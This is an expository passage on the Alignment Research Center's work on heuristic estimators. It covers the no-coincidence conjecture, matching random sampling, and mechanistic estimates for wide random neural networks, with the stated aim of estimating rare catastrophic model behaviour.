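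Combining the estimates by regression can give an impossible answer. The matrix with rows (4, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1) has permanent 0.41. The row and column estimates are both exactly 0.41, but the regression formula gives about −0.99, and a matrix of positive numbers can't have a negative permanent. For a related problem, the 2022 paper multiplies two such estimates and divides by the cruder third one. For this matrix, that rule gives 0.07, which is positive but too low. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), it gives 10.08, and the true value is 10.

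### Errors that the estimator cannot predict

The 2024 paper also proposes requiring that an estimator be unable to predict its own errors. Its example is estimating the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101 through √120. With no arguments, the estimate should be 20 × 4.5 = 90. A calculation showing that the sixth decimal digit of √101 is 5 raises the estimate to 90.5. After all 20 calculations, the estimate is the true sum, 78.

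Before seeing any of these calculations, the estimator should expect its later estimate to be 90 too. If it expected a higher figure, it should already have raised its estimate. In general, if the list B contains every argument in A, then

G( G(Y | B) | A ) = G(Y | A).

This is a version of the law of iterated expectations. A stronger condition also requires the error Y − G(Y | B) to appear uncorrelated with the estimator's estimate of any other quantity based only on arguments in B. Kosoy's orthogonality condition is similar, but it averages over random questions, while this one uses the estimator's own estimates of its errors.

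An estimator might satisfy the equation just by recognising expressions of the form G(Y | B) and printing the required answer. The equation also barely constrains how the estimator should answer simple questions, because even the equation's simplest cases involve the estimator's own code.

Christiano and colleagues therefore tried replacing the outer estimate with an average over a known distribution of questions, which leads to multiaccuracy. They tested this on the average product of n correlated normal variables. This average is an enormous sum, and each simple estimate adds up some of its terms. The best linear combination of two such estimates requires computing their correlation, which they proved is at least as hard as counting the satisfying assignments of a 3-SAT formula. An approximate combination takes polynomial time if the estimates don't overlap too much. Because of this result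 and the negative permanents, they concluded that the approach was unlikely to succeed.

### Does every coincidence have a reason?

The search for heuristic estimators assumes that good arguments exist to give them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers has proposed that if an apparently outrageous coincidence happens in mathematics, there is a reason for it. If 11% of pi's digits were 3s, for example, something would explain the excess. The Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* turns this idea into a precise conjecture about circuits.

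Each circuit turns 3n bits into 3n bits and is reversible, so different inputs always give different outputs. The coincidence is that no input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros. There are 2^(2n) inputs ending in n zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffling of the strings, each of these inputs has a 2^(−n) chance of giving an output that also ends in n zeros, and the probability that none does is about e^(−2^n). For n = 10, this is about 10^(−445).

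Some circuits, such as one that flips every bit, have this property for an obvious reason. According to the conjecture, there is always a reason that a fast program can check, given the circuit and an advice string of polynomial length. For every circuit with the property, the program would accept at least one advice string, and for 99% of random circuits it would accept none.

The 99% threshold makes the conjecture much weaker than a requirement for proofs. If the program had to be right about every circuit, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP, which means that "no" answers to NP questions also have short certificates. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, a forum post, shows that under an extra assumption, a slightly weaker version of the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger ones.

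The conjecture may be impossible to settle for a long time. NP = coNP would imply it, so a refutation would also prove P ≠ NP. The Alignment Research Center expects that if the conjecture is true, it is independent of ZFC, because it may be impossible to rule out that some circuit has the property by luck. The conjecture could also be true for an uninteresting reason. A program could satisfy an earlier version, about circuits that always output 1, just by testing a few random inputs.

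Dunbar and Aaronson (2025), in *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, propose a version of the conjecture for neural networks with random weights. Their version requires networks that give nearly independent outputs for different inputs. They show that very wide, deep networks do this exactly when the function applied at each neuron is nonlinear and averages zero over normally distributed inputs. The common ReLU function has a positive average, but subtracting about 0.4 from its output makes the average zero. They argue that if the conjecture is false, we should expect some circuits inside AI models to be inscrutable.

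### Matching random sampling

The usual way to estimate a program's average output is to run it on m random inputs and take the mean. The expected squared error is the variance of the output divided by m. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) proposes, as its matching sampling principle, that an estimate based on the program's structure can always do at least as well in about the same time. The estimator may use an explanation of the program, as long as the explanation isn't much longer than the program's parameters. To stop the explanation from stating the answer, the full version gives the program a second input, chosen at random, and the estimator has to estimate the average output for that input.

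The estimator must also be "mechanistic", meaning that it never assumes that unchecked inputs resemble checked ones. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2^30 scores 1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score.

Sampling 1,000 numbers typically gives an error of about 0.03. A mechanistic estimator can output 0 without checking any scores, on the presumption that they behave like independent coin flips. If they do, its error is typically about 0.00003, a thousand times smaller. The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about how the primes are distributed, implies that the total score up to N grows at most slightly faster than √N, as it would for coin flips.

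The center aims to estimate how often a trained AI model would behave catastrophically, even if the behavior is too rare to appear in any test. Developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

By the end of 2025, the center had mechanistic methods that compete with sampling on several random problems. One estimates the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula like the 3-SAT example, and another estimates the permanent of a matrix whose entries are randomly 1 or −1.

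Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, went further with multilayer perceptrons, a simple kind of layered neural network. The task is to find the average output of a given network with random weights over normally distributed inputs. Their method calculates the approximate means and correlations of each layer's neurons from those of the previous layer, without running any inputs through the network.

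For networks of width n with a fixed number of layers, the method provably reaches a squared error of ε² in time proportional to n/ε², compared with n²/ε² for sampling. The proof assumes that the activation functions are polynomials and that ε² is at most about 1/n².

On ReLU networks of width 256, the method's squared error was about 1,000 times smaller than sampling's with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 times smaller with four, for the same amount of arithmetic. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. The advantage is smaller in actual running time, because the current code spends most of its time on minor steps that account for few of the arithmetic operations.

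The method did especially well on rare events. It estimated probabilities of around one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%, using about as much arithmetic as 5,695 samples would need. With that many samples, there is a 99% chance of never seeing such an event. The Alignment Research Center has since launched a public contest to improve on these algorithms.

### From random networks to trained ones

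Matching sampling would not be enough for the center's purpose. Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one input in a billion. The variance is then about 10^(−9), so with a budget of 1,000 samples the principle allows a squared error of 10^(−12). An estimator that always outputs 0 has a squared error of 10^(−18), so it passes. The center expects mechanistic estimators to do much better than the principle requires on trained networks, because these have more structure to exploit, but it has not shown this.

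The guarantees so far apply to random weights. Wu and colleagues also used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* says that the center doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure and using it to improve an estimate, and that continued failure to find good examples would be "a huge red flag". The center also has no formal definition of "mechanistic", so nobody can yet prove or refute the general principle.

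Cryptography poses another problem. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that a fast observer learns nothing from its code beyond what its inputs and outputs show. If a network's weights were scrambled this way, no fast estimator could find the structure in them. The center hopes to avoid this by recording the structure while training creates it. That would require access to the whole training process, and finding the explanation would have to take no longer than training the network.
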